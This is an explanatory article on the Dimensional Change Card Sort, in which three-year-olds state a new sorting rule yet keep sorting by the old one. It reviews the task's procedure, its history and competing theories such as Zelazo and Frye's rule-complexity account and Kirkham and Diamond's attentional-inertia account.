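# Children who state a sorting rule yet fail to follow it

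## The card-sorting task and what three-year-olds do in it

The Dimensional Change Card Sort (DCCS) is a short task for young children. The child sorts picture cards by one feature, such as color, and then an adult asks the child to sort the same cards by another, such as shape. Developmental psychologists have used it since the mid-1990s to study how children learn to follow an instruction that conflicts with what they were just doing. Most three-year-olds sort without a mistake until the rule changes, then keep sorting by the old feature. Most five-year-olds switch. The three-year-olds haven't simply missed the rule change, since they can usually say where things go in the new game.

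In a version of the task that Zelazo, Frye and Rapus ran in 1996, the child kept both hands on a pair of hand prints and answered by naming a box. One box had a figurine of Ernie on it and the other had one of Big Bird, both characters from *Sesame Street*. In the first game the cards went by color, and red ones belonged to Big Bird. In the second, the shape game, rabbits belonged to Ernie. Zelazo, Muller and colleagues describe the exchange in *The development of executive function in early childhood* (2003). The experimenter would ask whose box the rabbits go in when playing the shape game, and the child would say Ernie's. The experimenter would then tell the child to play the shape game, present a red rabbit, and ask whose box it goes in. The child would say Big Bird's, which was the right answer in the color game.

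### How the task works

The child sorts a small stack of cards into two trays. A target card above each tray shows what goes there and stays in view throughout, such as a blue rabbit on the left and a red boat on the right. The cards to sort show red rabbits and blue boats. Each is a conflict card, meaning that it matches one target card in color and the other in shape. A red rabbit goes to the right with the red boat in the color game, and to the left with the blue rabbit in the shape game. Every correct answer therefore flips when the game changes. Color and shape are the usual dimensions, or kinds of features to sort by, though size and number also work.

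In the first game, called the pre-switch phase, the experimenter tells the child that red cards go in one tray and blue cards go in the other, then places one card of each kind to demonstrate. For each card after that, the experimenter repeats the rules, says what the card is and asks where it goes, and the child puts it face down in a tray. Whether the child is right or wrong, the experimenter says only something like "Let's do another."

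After five or six cards, the experimenter explicitly tells the child that the game has changed. In one version, the experimenter says, "We're not going to play the color game anymore. No way." The experimenter then gives the new pair of rules and repeats them before every card of the second game (the post-switch phase), so a child who sorts a card incorrectly has heard the correct rule seconds earlier.

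In the second game, the experimenter does not demonstrate the new rules or give the child feedback on the sorting. Three- to four-year-olds did better when Towse and colleagues (2000) added a demonstration, so the standard task specifically tests whether a child can switch rules from verbal instructions alone. Feedback also helps, but Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003), in *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task*, cite work by Yerys and Munakata in which a substantial number of three-year-olds kept sorting the old way even after being told it was wrong.

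A child can make one mistake in the second game and still pass. Frye, Zelazo and Palfai (1995), who ran the first study with what is now the standard version, gave five cards per game and required four correct in the second. The later protocol, as PhenX Toolkit's *Cognitive Flexibility (Dimensional Change Card Sort)* summarizes it, has six cards per game and requires five correct. It normally excludes from scoring any child who sorted fewer than five cards correctly in the first game, because a child who never followed the first rule cannot switch away from it. The task takes about five minutes, according to Zelazo's *The Dimensional Change Card Sort (DCCS)* (2006).

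Laboratories vary the procedure, and some variations make the failure more surprising. Kirkham and her coauthors began with practice on cards that posed no conflict. Children sorted red and blue grapes by color, and yellow trucks and yellow stars by shape. Since neither target card showed grapes and neither was yellow, each practice card matched only one target. All but one of the children (a boy who did not know his colors) completed this practice, so they had already switched from sorting by one dimension to sorting by the other before the test began.

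Before each test card, the experimenter either stated the rules or asked the child to show them, roughly alternating between the two. Knowledge questions, such as "Where do the trucks go?", were about the current rule and included only the relevant feature. The experimenter praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones, but gave no feedback on the sorting itself. A three-year-old could thus point to the correct tray for trucks, hear "Excellent!", and then put a truck card in the other tray.

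### How many children fail, and in what way

In the 1995 study, every child sorted correctly in the first game. In the second, 65% of the three- to four-year-olds failed and 75% of the five-year-olds passed. Frye, Zelazo and Palfai then gave the same children another round with two different dimensions and got similar results: 70% of the younger group failed and 70% of the older group passed. This shows that the difficulty is not specific to color and shape. Children who fail keep sorting by whichever dimension came first, whether color or shape, so they are not just sorting by the feature they like better.

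A quarter of the five-year-olds also failed, so not all children pass by age five. Failure rates among younger children vary a good deal between research groups. When Kirkham and colleagues gave the standard task, 42% of the 19 three-year-olds and 92% of the 12 four-year-olds switched. In *Development of reference assignment in children*, a later study that compared the task with another skill, 5 of 20 three-year-olds and 16 of 24 five-year-olds passed. This improvement with age is typical, though the five-year-olds' pass rate looks rather low. Zelazo and colleagues found the lowest rate of these studies in the first experiment of their 2003 monograph, where only 2 of 36 children, from a sample aged 33 to 48 months, sorted at least eight of ten cards correctly after the switch.

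Age cannot explain the large gap between 2 out of 36 and 42%, because the children in the monograph's experiment were on average a couple of months older than the Boston three-year-olds, who did much better. The groups are small, which accounts for some of the difference. The scripts also differed. The Boston experimenters named only the relevant feature of each card ("Here's a blue one"), had given practice with both features, and kept asking knowledge questions. The experimenters in the other study named both features ("Here's a brown plane") and gave ten cards in the first game instead of six. Any of these differences might make switching easier or harder, and we cannot tell which one did by comparing two laboratories. It is safest to treat "most three-year-olds fail" as the finding and to put little weight on any particular percentage.

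The pattern of failure varies much less across studies than the failure rate. In 89% of cases in the 1995 study, a child was right on all five cards of the second game or wrong on all five. The corresponding figure was 83% across the four versions of the task in the Boston study, and 93% in the study of reference assignment. A child who sorted cards into two trays at random would get all five right or all five wrong about 6% of the time. Most failing children are following a rule very consistently, and are not confused or inattentive in any ordinary sense. Because every card is a conflict card, each wrong answer in the shape game is the one that would be right in the color game.

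Psychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing with an old response or rule after it has stopped being correct. Because the pattern is all-or-nothing, few children score near the pass mark, so its exact value matters less than it otherwise would.

### The four experiments of 1996

Zelazo, Frye and Rapus tested whether children perseverate because they have not taken in the new rule. In their first experiment, they interrupted three- to four-year-olds while they were perseverating. They asked a child who was sorting by color when the rule was shape questions such as "Where do the boats go in the shape game?" The child almost always pointed to the correct box. The experimenter said, in effect, good, now do that, and handed over a card. Nearly all the children went back to sorting by color.

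The task became famous for this knowledge-action gap, in which children correctly state what to do and then don't do it. Zelazo and colleagues read the result as showing that the children consciously knew the new rules and could put them into words, but still used the old ones. The result does at least rule out the simplest explanation, that the children were not listening. But the question is easy. Only one target card shows a boat, so nothing in the question suggests the other tray, whereas the card in the child's hand has a color as well as a shape. When Munakata and Yerys (2001) included both features in the question and asked where the *red* trucks go in the shape game, many children got the question wrong too.

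A second possible explanation is that sorting five or six cards by color forms a habit that a small child cannot break. But in the second experiment, children sorted only one card in the first game and still perseverated. Zelazo and colleagues conclude that an overlearned response is an unlikely cause, "although not impossible." That caution seems right, because in the standard procedure a child has also heard the first rules several times and watched an adult sort two cards by them, so a single turn is not quite a single exposure. Still, the tendency to perseverate develops quickly, which is a problem for any theory that requires long practice in the first game.

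The third and fourth experiments had children answer aloud, with their hands resting on the hand prints, instead of placing the cards. This removed one possible cause of their errors, since a child who has reached to the left for every red card might do so again out of habit, despite knowing better. Nearly all the children still failed to switch, and those same children answered the knowledge questions correctly. The session with Ernie and Big Bird comes from the fourth experiment.

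That is good evidence against a purely motor explanation. The child said both the right answer and the wrong one aloud, a few seconds apart, so the gap is not simply between what children can say and what they do with their hands. Other kinds of persistence are still possible. A child might be repeating a spoken response, such as "Big Bird" for red things, or something earlier in the process, such as a way of looking at the cards.

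Some children may notice that they are sorting incorrectly. Kirkham and her coauthors observed informally that some of their three-year-olds became agitated while perseverating. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that a child is calmly playing the wrong game.

### Where the task comes from

Psychologists class the DCCS as a test of executive function, the processes by which people direct thought and action toward a goal. They often divide these processes into inhibition, working memory and switching. Inhibition is suppressing a response, or attention to something, that would otherwise dominate. Working memory is holding information in mind while using it to guide action; a standard test is repeating a string of digits backward, which requires remembering the digits while reordering them. Switching, which many authors call cognitive flexibility, is moving from one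 way of handling a thing to another. The DCCS is officially a measure of switching, but *Toddlers Using Tablets*, in describing a tablet game based on it, notes that performance also draws on working memory and inhibition. A failing score does not by itself show which of the three a child had trouble with.

For a related reason, Zelazo and colleagues are wary of attributing a child's failure to poor inhibition or poor flexibility, which can just rename the failure. They point out that one research group classified the same adult card-sorting test under "Perseveration/Disinhibition" and another under "Cognitive Flexibility," but neither label explains what goes on in the person's head. They prefer to define executive function by what it does, which is to solve a problem by representing it, planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. This definition doesn't identify the mechanism,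 but it gives a reason to favor very simple tasks, which don't require most of those steps.

The method goes back to the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky, Alexander Luria and Alexei Leontiev, who began in the 1920s to study how speech comes to control behavior. In their tasks, an adult tells the child a rule and then watches whether the child follows it. The best known has the child squeeze a rubber bulb when a red light comes on but not when a green one does. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes children between two and two and a half who heard only the first half of this rule, the part about the red light. The instruction itself set off the squeezing, and the children squeezed at once without waiting for any light.

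In a dissertation on the theory that speech regulates movement, Bloor discusses a failure to replicate Luria's results, and he judged that his own experimental findings raised severe difficulties for the theory. The card-sorting research does not depend on Luria being right, because it borrowed mainly the form of his test.

A simpler sorting task came between the bulb task and the DCCS. In 1991 Zelazo and Reznick gave children one unchanging pair of rules for sorting cards: things found inside the house go in one box, and things found outside go in the other. Three-year-olds sorted correctly, but children aged 31 and 33.5 months did not, although the younger children did better when the experimenter only asked whether something, such as a snowman, belongs inside or outside. In a follow-up, the experimenter reminded 32-month-olds of both rules, told them, for example, that a card showed something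 that goes outside, and rewarded correct sorting with a sticker. The children still could not sort systematically, and when they made mistakes, they tended to reuse the box they had used last.

At two and a half, children show a gap between knowing a single pair of rules and following them. This gap closes by about three, but three-year-olds then show another on the DCCS. Any explanation of the later gap has to be consistent with their ability to follow a single pair of rules.

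The other ancestor is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg published in 1948. The person matches cards that vary in color, shape and number to four target cards. The experimenter never states the rule, so the person has to work it out from being told whether each match is right. After a run of correct answers, the experimenter changes the rule without saying so. Clinicians have long used the test with adults, including patients with damage to the front of the brain, who often perseverate, or keep sorting by the old rule. Children do not usually do well on it until they are between 9 and 11.

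The DCCS uses a child's version of the Wisconsin test's materials, but it removes the parts that make mistakes on that test hard to interpret. An adult who keeps sorting by color on the Wisconsin test might not have noticed that the rule changed, might not have thought of shape as a possibility, or might have drawn the wrong lesson from being told "wrong." In the DCCS, the three-year-old doesn't have to discover any of this, because the experimenter announces the change, states the new rule, and repeats it before every card.

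These children can sort by shape, and do so without error if shape comes first. When the game changes from color to shape, they know that it has changed and can point to where the trucks go in the new game. Yet they still sort card after card by color, and the reason remains a puzzle.

Four explanations have dominated the debate. Zelazo and Frye hold that three-year-olds know both pairs of rules but cannot yet join them under a higher-order rule for choosing which pair to use in each game. Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond hold that children's attention stays on the feature that was relevant first, and they cannot yet shift it. Morton and Munakata hold that children keep the new rule in mind too weakly to overcome a bias left by sorting by the old one. Perner and his coworkers hold that children do not yet understand that the same card can be described either as a red thing or as a rabbit.

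## The view that children cannot yet combine two sets of rules

Philip Zelazo and Douglas Frye think that a three-year-old who keeps sorting by color knows both the color rules and the shape rules, and lacks only a rule for choosing between them. They call their account the Cognitive Complexity and Control (CCC) theory. It covers executive function in general, and the card-sorting task is its main test case. Its central claim is that children gain control over their actions as they become able to make and use more complex rules.

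Zelazo and Frye mean "rule" literally. They assume that people make up rules on the spot, often in silent speech, to deal with the problem at hand. Zelazo and colleagues give the example of mailing a letter. "If I see a mailbox, then I need to mail this letter" is a simple rule. Suppose it holds only before 5 p.m., and after that the letter has to go to the post office. The mailbox rule now falls under a rule about the time of day, so a person has to check the time before knowing what to do about a mailbox.

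### The rules as a tree

The rules of the card-sorting task have the same form. With a blue rabbit above the left tray and a red boat above the right one, they are:

- If we are playing the color game, then
  - if it is red, put it on the right;
  - if it is blue, put it on the left.
- If we are playing the shape game, then
  - if it is a rabbit, put it on the left;
  - if it is a boat, put it on the right.

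The two outer lines form the higher-order rule. Zelazo and colleagues call the condition in each line a setting condition. They measure complexity by the number of levels in the tree, which is roughly how many "ifs" a person must go through to reach an action. By this measure, ten color rules are no more complex than two.

Children can use more levels as they get older:

| Age | What the child can use | Where the child gets stuck |
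|---|---|---|
| About two and a half | One rule: "if red, right" | Sorting by a pair of rules |
| Three | One pair: "if red, right; if blue, left" | Switching to a second pair that conflicts with the first |
| About four to five | Both pairs, under a rule about which game it is | Harder tasks that need a further level |

On this theory, the three-year-old's trouble is one case of a recurring problem. Each new level gives children more control, but until they reach the next one, they can't choose between two conflicting sets of rules at that level, so they sometimes fail to use what they know.

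The evidence for the youngest group is somewhat mixed. Kirkham and colleagues, in summarizing the theory, write that children of two and a half tend to put every card in the first box, as they would if they had only one rule. But the 32-month-olds who had to sort inside things from outside things rarely did that. Zelazo and colleagues took these children's errors to mean that they had started to use the rules but could not keep using them. Forgetting does not seem to be the reason. In a second experiment in Zelazo and Reznick's 1991 study, *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, children of this age who got help remembering the rules as they sorted did no better than a group without the help.

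### Why a child who knows both pairs uses the old one

According to Zelazo and Frye, a three-year-old knows the pair of color rules and the pair of shape rules, but has never considered one pair in relation to the other. The child therefore doesn't notice that they conflict, and doesn't decide between them. Which pair the child uses depends on circumstances such as how the experimenter words a question or how the child has handled the same situation before.

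This view explains the gap between knowledge and action fairly directly. "Where do the rabbits go in the shape game?" mentions only rabbits, so the child uses the shape pair and points to the correct tray. A red rabbit fits both pairs, and because the child has just been sorting red rabbits by color, the child uses the color pair again. An adult sees that the answer and the action contradict each other, but seeing this requires comparing the two pairs of rules.

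This account also implies that the child is mistaken about what to do, rather than trying to sort by shape and failing. Some evidence supports this. Three-year-olds who watch a puppet make the same error tend to judge that the puppet is sorting correctly, although they have no response of their own to hold back. Children also answered incorrectly when Munakata and Yerys asked about *red* trucks in the shape game. Zelazo and colleagues took this as support for their account, because a question that names both features fits both pairs of rules, just as the card does, and so should be equally hard. However, Kirkham and her coauthors noticed that some children became agitated, which is hard for this account to explain, since a child who sees no conflict should have nothing to be upset about.

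A bigger difficulty is that the experimenter says "shape game" and repeats the shape rules before every card. These instructions are also part of the child's current situation, and they are more recent than the color game. The original theory gives no clear reason why past sorting should affect the child more than an instruction given seconds ago.

### Reflection and levels of consciousness

In Zelazo's view, children become more able with age to reflect, which means thinking about a rule they have been using. Reflection makes them aware that they know both pairs of rules. They need this awareness to put both pairs under a higher-order rule, which lets them choose between the pairs.

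Zelazo built this into a broader model in which consciousness has levels. At a low level, a child is aware of something, such as a red card or the rule for red cards. When the brain processes that experience again, the child can think about the experience itself, at a higher level of consciousness. Zelazo and colleagues link this reprocessing to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Each round of reprocessing should let the child recall more, build more complex rules and have more control over action. In a lecture described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules*, Zelazo said a person can be "conscious of something at one level but not at a higher level." In this model, a three-year-old is conscious of the color rules while using them, and of the shape rules while answering a question about them, but isn't conscious of having two sets of rules to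 choose from.

Zelazo and colleagues go further and suggest that three-year-olds don't yet understand color as a dimension at all, even though they can sort by it. They illustrate this with Vygotsky's description of a boy who had no formal schooling. Asked how a tree differs from a log, the boy said he had never seen a tree. When someone pointed to the lime tree outside his window, he said it was a lime tree. He knew lime trees, but he had not thought about trees as a category. Likewise, a child can know where red and blue things go without thinking of these as *color* rules, which one could follow or set aside in favor of shape rules.

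Nobody observes the reflection itself. Kirkham and Diamond (2003), in *Sorting between theories of perseveration*, ask how a researcher could tell that a child has reflected on a rule, other than by seeing the child succeed at the task. If success is the only sign of reflection, then reflection can't explain the success. The same problem applies to the silent speech in which children supposedly make up their rules. Children with better verbal ability tend to do better on the DCCS, as one would expect if they talk themselves through it, but the correlation could have many other explanations. Zelazo and colleagues themselves list self-directed speech among the things that researchers still need to test more directly.

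### Another way to count complexity

Halford and his coworkers also explain cognitive development by complexity, but they measure it by the number of variables a person must relate to one another at the same time. For example, "X is greater than Y" relates two variables. They put the median age at which children can handle one variable at one year, two at two years, three at five years and four at eleven years.

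The two theories make different predictions about a task in which a child must use color and shape together, for example by finding the place for a red boat in a grid with colors along one side and shapes along the other. As Zelazo and colleagues describe Halford's theory, this should be about as hard as switching from color to shape, since both involve two relations. In CCC theory, the grid should be harder, because switching requires a hierarchy but never requires the child to think about both dimensions at once. In 1995, Frye, Zelazo and Palfai compared the grid task, switching, and sorting by a single dimension, and found that the grid was the hardest. This result favors CCC theory's count of levels over Halford's count of relations, though it comes from one experiment by the researchers who proposed CCC theory.

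Halford's group also disagrees with Zelazo and Frye about what causes development. The group attributes it to experience in a particular area, which lets a child process more at once, while Zelazo and Frye attribute it mostly to reflection, which improves with age.

### Four rules that do not conflict

A much simpler explanation would be that three-year-olds can remember only two rules, so those who are remembering the color rules can't also remember the shape rules. Study 1 of the 2003 monograph by Zelazo and colleagues tests this by giving children four rules that never require them to treat the same card in two ways.

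In the first experiment, 41 children did the standard task and two new versions, in varying order. The new versions had four trays and four rules for a single dimension. For example, a child might sort rabbits, cats, dogs and monkeys, each into its own tray. In one version, all four kinds of card came up throughout. In the other, the first ten cards used two of the rules and the last ten used the other two, to mimic the standard task's switch from one pair of rules to another. Of the 36 children who sorted correctly in the first game of the standard task, 34 passed the first new version and 31 passed the second, although guessing would have been right only a quarter of the time. Twenty-eight of the 36 passed both new versions but failed the standard task.

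This result isn't decisive, because a child might succeed by remembering only "match the animals." So the second experiment made children switch from color to shape halfway through. The four target cards showed a blue rabbit, a red boat, a green flower and a yellow car. Sixteen children sorted blue boats and red rabbits by color, then yellow flowers and green cars by shape. Each card they sorted matched one target in color and another in shape. Thirteen of the children succeeded.

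The third experiment used four broader categories, with separate trays for things that walk, things people wear, things people ride and things people eat. The cards showed items such as a jacket, a truck and a fried egg, so the children had to work out which rule applied to each one. Twenty children did both this task and the standard one.

| Experiment | Version | Average correct, last ten cards |
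|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 1.9 |
| 1 | Four rules, all in use throughout | 9.0 |
| 1 | Four rules, two at a time | 8.2 |
| 2 | Two color rules, then two shape rules for different cards | 7.9 |
| 3 | Standard | 4.4 |
| 3 | Four broad categories | 8.7 |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that three-year-olds can hold only two rules in mind. Kirkham and colleagues, who reject CCC theory, agree. They point out that three-year-olds also do well when no target cards are in view, even though this should make it harder to remember where each card goes.

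Memory might still matter. Morton and Munakata propose that a child's memory of the new rules could be strong enough when nothing competes with them but too weak when something does, and Zelazo and colleagues accept that Study 1 doesn't rule this out. In the third experiment, children who did better with the four categories also tended to do better on the standard task, so remembering rules may well be necessary for switching, even if it isn't enough.

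Study 1 is weaker evidence that children fail because they lack a higher-order rule. In the second experiment, children sorted new cards by shape, in colors they had not been sorting by. A rival theory might hold that children's attention gets stuck on red and blue, which would also make this version easier. All three experiments show that conflict over the same cards matters, but this is consistent with all the main theories.

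### The revised theory

Later experiments in the monograph led to a change in the theory. In one version of the task, children sorted red rabbits and blue boats by color, and then had to sort green rabbits and yellow boats by shape. Their old rules about red and blue no longer applied to anything, so under the original theory they should have had little trouble, but many of them failed.

The revised theory adds that when a child sorts by color in the first game, selecting the color rules over the shape rules makes the color rules more active and suppresses the shape rules. Both effects last into the second game, so the child has to revive the suppressed shape rules and use them instead of the still-active color rules. The suppression seems to occur only when the cards in the first game offer a competing way to sort.

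According to the revised theory, young children make these errors partly because they inhibited the shape rules too well and can't undo it, whereas a common idea is that they can't inhibit enough. The revised theory also explains why children keep sorting the old way seconds after hearing a new instruction, since the instruction refers to rules they suppressed during the first game.

In the revised theory, three-year-olds fail because of activation and suppression, and the higher-order rule explains only why older children pass. A child who has this rule can deliberately choose the suppressed rules, just as an adult could switch after a hundred cards, perhaps a little more slowly. The revised theory fits the results better than the original, but it is also more like its rivals. Someone who accepts that the first game has lasting effects could still think that older children overcome them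 in another way, such as through better control of attention.

### Reversal games

The most direct objection is that nearly all three-year-olds succeed at a reversal game that seems to have the same tree of rules. Children first put dogs with a dog and airplanes with an airplane, and then play a "silly" game in which dogs go with the airplane and airplanes go with the dog. Each game has two rules, and every card changes trays in the second game. Kirkham and Diamond regard the children's success as a refutation of CCC theory.

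The reversal game arguably fits the theory's diagram better than the card-sorting task does. In the general version of Zelazo and colleagues' tree, two rules conflict when the same condition leads to different actions in different settings. The reversal game's rules, "if it's a dog, put it here" and "if it's a dog, put it there," conflict in this way. In the card-sorting task, the rules have different conditions, "red" and "rabbit," and conflict only because one card meets both.

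Zelazo and colleagues reply that children need a higher-order rule only when the conflicting rules belong to different dimensions. Dogs and airplanes are both kinds of shape, so the silly game uses only one branch of the tree. They had some evidence for this from their own experiments, in which three-year-olds could usually sort a card that was half green and half blue one way in the "green game" and the other way in the "blue game."

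That evidence supports the claim that changing dimensions makes the task hard, but it doesn't explain why. Zelazo and Frye apply the same tree to false-belief tasks, in which a child has to say what someone else wrongly thinks, such as that a sponge made to look like a rock really is a rock. There, "if you're asking about me" and "if you're asking about my friend" count as setting conditions. It is hard to see why two people's points of view should count when a normal game and a silly game do not. Without an independent way to tell what counts as a dimension, researchers risk deciding that a task has the extra level because children find it hard. Kirkham and her coauthors have a simpler explanation, that the silly game never requires a child to stop attending to one feature and attend to another.

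### Adults who slow down

The second objection is that adults, who can use a two-level tree, still respond more slowly when they have to switch from one dimension to the other, as Kirkham and colleagues point out. If lacking the tree is what makes switching difficult, adults shouldn't find it difficult.

Zelazo and colleagues answer that being able to use a higher-order rule doesn't mean using it without effort. Reflection takes time, so one would expect a delay. They add that adults answer correctly if they have enough time, whereas three-year-olds get it wrong even with no time limit. This seems a fair reply, because a theory about why children fail doesn't have to imply that success is effortless.

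However, the adults Kirkham and Diamond tested were faster on whichever dimension came first, and this lasted through a long session, even on cards where they did not have to switch. The need for reflection should be the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the first dimension kept its advantage. Lasting activation, from the revised theory, might explain it, but then the adults' delay comes from something left over from the first game, and the tree explains little of it.

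### Can the theory be wrong?

Kirkham and Diamond also complain that no result seems to count against CCC theory. They cite the finding that many three-year-olds switch successfully if they name the relevant feature of each card themselves. Happaney and Zelazo (2003), in *Inhibition as a problem in the psychology of behavior*, replied that naming might help children reflect, or might help in some other way, and that neither possibility would undermine the theory. They did suggest a useful test of whether naming simply moves a child's bias from color to shape. If it does, the child should keep sorting by shape when told to go back to color. However, neither outcome would refute the theory.

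The charge is too broad. The three-year-olds in Study 1 could have failed with four rules that did not conflict, which would have been a real problem for the theory. The charge applies much better to the concept of reflection, which explains success after the fact and has no measure of its own. *When in competition against engrained habits*, a commentary on a related debate, argues more generally that a theory of executive function must break down its higher-level construct and connect it to theories about adults.

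A later result is harder to explain on this view, and it comes from a group that includes one of the monograph's authors. In *Use it or lose it*, Marcovitch, Boseovski and Knapp (2007) gave four- and five-year-olds a second game of 30 cards. Some cards matched the same target card in both color and shape, so a child could sort them correctly without thinking about the rules. These easy cards made up 20% of the cards in one condition and 80% in the other. The rest were conflict cards, which matched one target in color and the other in shape. Children sorted a smaller share of the conflict cards correctly when most of the cards were easy, even when the experimenter repeated the rules before every card.

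The tree is the same in both conditions, and so equally complex. Marcovitch and colleagues say that a complexity theory therefore has trouble explaining the difference. They think children can lose track of the goal on the easy cards, because those cards don't remind them that it matters which game they are playing. Zelazo and Frye could answer, as they do about adults, that children who can use a higher-order rule won't always use it. That is reasonable, but they would then need something besides the number of levels in the tree to explain what keeps the rule in use from one card to the next.

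## The view that attention stays stuck on the old feature

According to Kirkham and colleagues, a three-year-old is ready to sort by the new rule until the card appears. Suppose a child has finished the color game and has just pointed to the correct tray for trucks in the shape game. The experimenter then holds up a card with a blue truck. The child still knows where trucks go, but the color catches the child's attention because it mattered a minute ago. The child thinks of the card as a blue thing and puts it in the tray with the blue star.

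Kirkham and her coauthors call the tendency to keep attending to the old feature attentional inertia. Overcoming it requires inhibiting attention, which they think three-year-olds are not yet good at. They don't claim that the child overlooks the card's shape, since three-year-olds can easily name both features when asked. They compare the problem to seeing an ambiguous drawing, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Gopnik and Rosati (2001) found that three-year-olds keep seeing whichever image they saw first, even after being told about the other, while most five-year-olds can switch between the two.

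Unlike the original CCC theory, this account gives a reason why children go back to the first game's rule seconds after hearing the new one. The card appears after the instruction and draws the child's attention back to the old feature, so the child has to suppress that response each time. Simple knowledge questions don't trigger it, but a question about blue trucks does, because the child pictures something with both features. The target cards strengthen the effect because they also show the old colors, which would explain why three-year-olds do well without them.

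On this view, adults have the same inertia but can overcome it by taking a little longer. Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed adults pairs of characters such as "N2" and had them judge either whether the letter was a vowel or whether the digit was even. Switching between the judgments slowed them much more when each character was relevant to one of the judgments than when one character was a neutral symbol.

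### Attention rather than a practiced movement

An older view, which Zelazo and colleagues trace to Luria, also attributes the error to poor inhibition, but of a response rather than of attention. On this view, the child means to put the blue truck with the red truck but can't stop reaching for the tray they had been using for blue cards. On the newer view, the child chooses that tray deliberately because they are still attending to color. The older view doesn't easily explain why some children make the same error when answering aloud, or approve of it when a puppet makes it.

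Rennie, Bull and Diamond (2004), in *Executive Functioning in Preschoolers*, tried to separate the two kinds of inhibition by giving 33 Scottish children, aged 30 to 46 months, three versions of the task. One was the standard version. Another had four trays, with target cards showing a colorless truck, a colorless star, plain red and plain blue. Children still sorted conflict cards, but the shape game used different trays from the color game, so they had no old response to those trays to undo. Color could still attract their attention, and the color trays were still there if they gave in to it. The third version kept the usual two trays but used different cards, each matching only one target. For example, a child might sort red boats and blue birds by color, then yellow trucks and green stars by shape.

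Twenty-one children sorted correctly in the first game of all three versions. Of these, 2 switched in the standard version, 7 with four trays and 20 with cards that matched only one target. The rise from 2 to 7 was not statistically significant, though with so few children it could still be real. Significantly more children switched with the cards that matched only one target than in either of the other versions, including children of only two and a half.

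So removing the old response to a tray does little to help most three-year-olds. Attention is harder to identify as the cause, because the easiest version removed every kind of conflict at once. Rennie and colleagues acknowledge that none of their versions eased only the demand on attention. CCC theory also predicts that children will succeed when the rules don't conflict over the same cards.

An inhibition theory of either kind has to explain why children perseverate after sorting a single card. Kirkham and colleagues answer that one event can create a bias. They point out that infants who have found a toy in one hiding place, even just once, may search there again after watching someone hide it in another. More repetition should still strengthen the bias, and there is some evidence that it does. *A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort* (2015), which combined 426 conditions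 from 69 reports, found that the number of cards in the first game helped predict whether children switched.

### Four versions of the task

In a 2003 experiment, Kirkham and her coauthors tried to make the old feature easier or harder to ignore without changing the rules. They tested 67 three-year-olds and 52 four-year-olds, and each child did one of four versions of the task. The cards they sorted showed blue trucks and red stars, and the target cards showed a red truck and a blue star.

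In the standard version, the experimenter named the relevant feature of each card ("Here's a truck"), and sorted cards lay face down. The other versions each changed one thing:

- **Label:** The child named the feature. The experimenter asked "What shape is this one?" or "What color is this one?" for the first card of each game, and after that just "What's this one?"
- **Sleeve:** The experimenter showed the card, then slipped it into an envelope before the child sorted it. This hid the old feature, but the child had to remember what was on the card.
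- **Face-up:** Sorted cards stayed visible in the trays. After a color game, a child began the shape game looking at a blue truck under the blue star.

The researchers predicted that naming would help three-year-olds most, that the sleeve would help them less because it would add to the load on memory, and that visible cards would make even four-year-olds fail.

| Version | Three-year-olds who switched | Four-year-olds who switched |
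|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% (8 of 19) | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Label | 78% (14 of 18) | No significant difference from standard (13 children) |
| Sleeve | 57% (8 of 14) | 62% (8 of 13) |
| Face-up | 25% (4 of 16) | 57% (8 of 14) |

Three-year-olds who named the feature did significantly better than those in the standard version (p = .027) and those who sorted face up (p = .002). They were on average slightly younger than the other three-year-olds, so age can't explain their success. The sleeve result did not differ significantly from any of the others, and the drop from 42% to 25% with cards face up was not significant. For four-year-olds, the drop from 92% to 57% with cards face up was just significant (p = .048), while the drop to 62% with the sleeve was not (p = .078).

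These results are fragile because each group had only 12 to 19 children. If one fewer three-year-old had switched in the label version, its advantage over the standard version would not have been significant at the usual .05 level. The four-year-olds' result would also not have been significant if one more of them had switched with cards face up.

The face-up result has another possible explanation. There were only two kinds of card to sort, so when the shape game began, a child holding a blue truck could see an identical blue truck in the wrong tray. Matching the two cards would be a natural mistake even for a child who was not especially attending to color. The problem with the sleeve is that the child had already seen the whole card before it was hidden. If seeing a conflict card captures attention, hiding it afterward may be too late.

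### Why naming the feature helps

The label result is the most interesting of the four because children already heard the right word in the standard version. Three-year-olds usually failed when an adult said "Here's a truck" but usually passed when they said "a truck" themselves. Kirkham and colleagues conclude that it matters that children this age do the naming themselves. They suggest that hearing an adult do it may help four-year-olds somewhat, which could be one reason their four-year-olds did so well in the standard version.

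They also noticed how children answered "What's this one?" A blue truck can be called "blue" or "a truck," but after the first card of the second game, the three-year-olds kept naming the newly relevant feature without another hint. The researchers take this as evidence that naming had redirected the children's attention. It does suggest that one specific question can get a three-year-old to focus on the new feature while the old one is still visible. But 4 of the 18 children still failed to switch, so naming a card by its shape does not guarantee that a child will sort it by shape.

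Towse, Redbond and colleagues (2000), in *Understanding the dimensional change card sort*, had already found something similar. They told three-year-olds who were still sorting the old way to name the relevant feature of the next card, and many then sorted correctly. This complements the Boston experiment because the same child fails and then succeeds, so the improvement can't come from having brighter children in one group. However, the children might have taken the new instruction as a hint that something was wrong. They may also have been close to switching anyway. Rennie and colleagues point out that the children in this study were about 42 to 52 months old and that most passed the standard task.

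Other research supports the basic finding. In *A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort*, children tended to switch more often when experimenters prompted them to name the cards than when experimenters named them. They also switched more often when the new feature stood out more. Towse and colleagues had concluded that the prominence of a card's features might matter more than any inflexibility about rules.

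One result in the meta-analysis fits the attention account less well. Children tended to switch less often when experimenters used the standard cards but told them to reverse the rules. If the account were right, reversing the rules should be as easy with these cards as it was in the "silly" game with dogs and airplanes. Children's trouble with the standard cards suggests that a feature can interfere even when it was never relevant.

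Some evidence of slow shifting comes from outside card sorting. In *Roses Are Red, Socks Are Blue*, three-year-olds heard a voice identify objects by either name or color, and then the voice switched to the other. The children became slower to look at the right object, but only on the trials right after the switch. In the DCCS, most children who fail do so on every card. Something in card sorting must therefore keep renewing the problem, and on the attention account it is the conflict cards.

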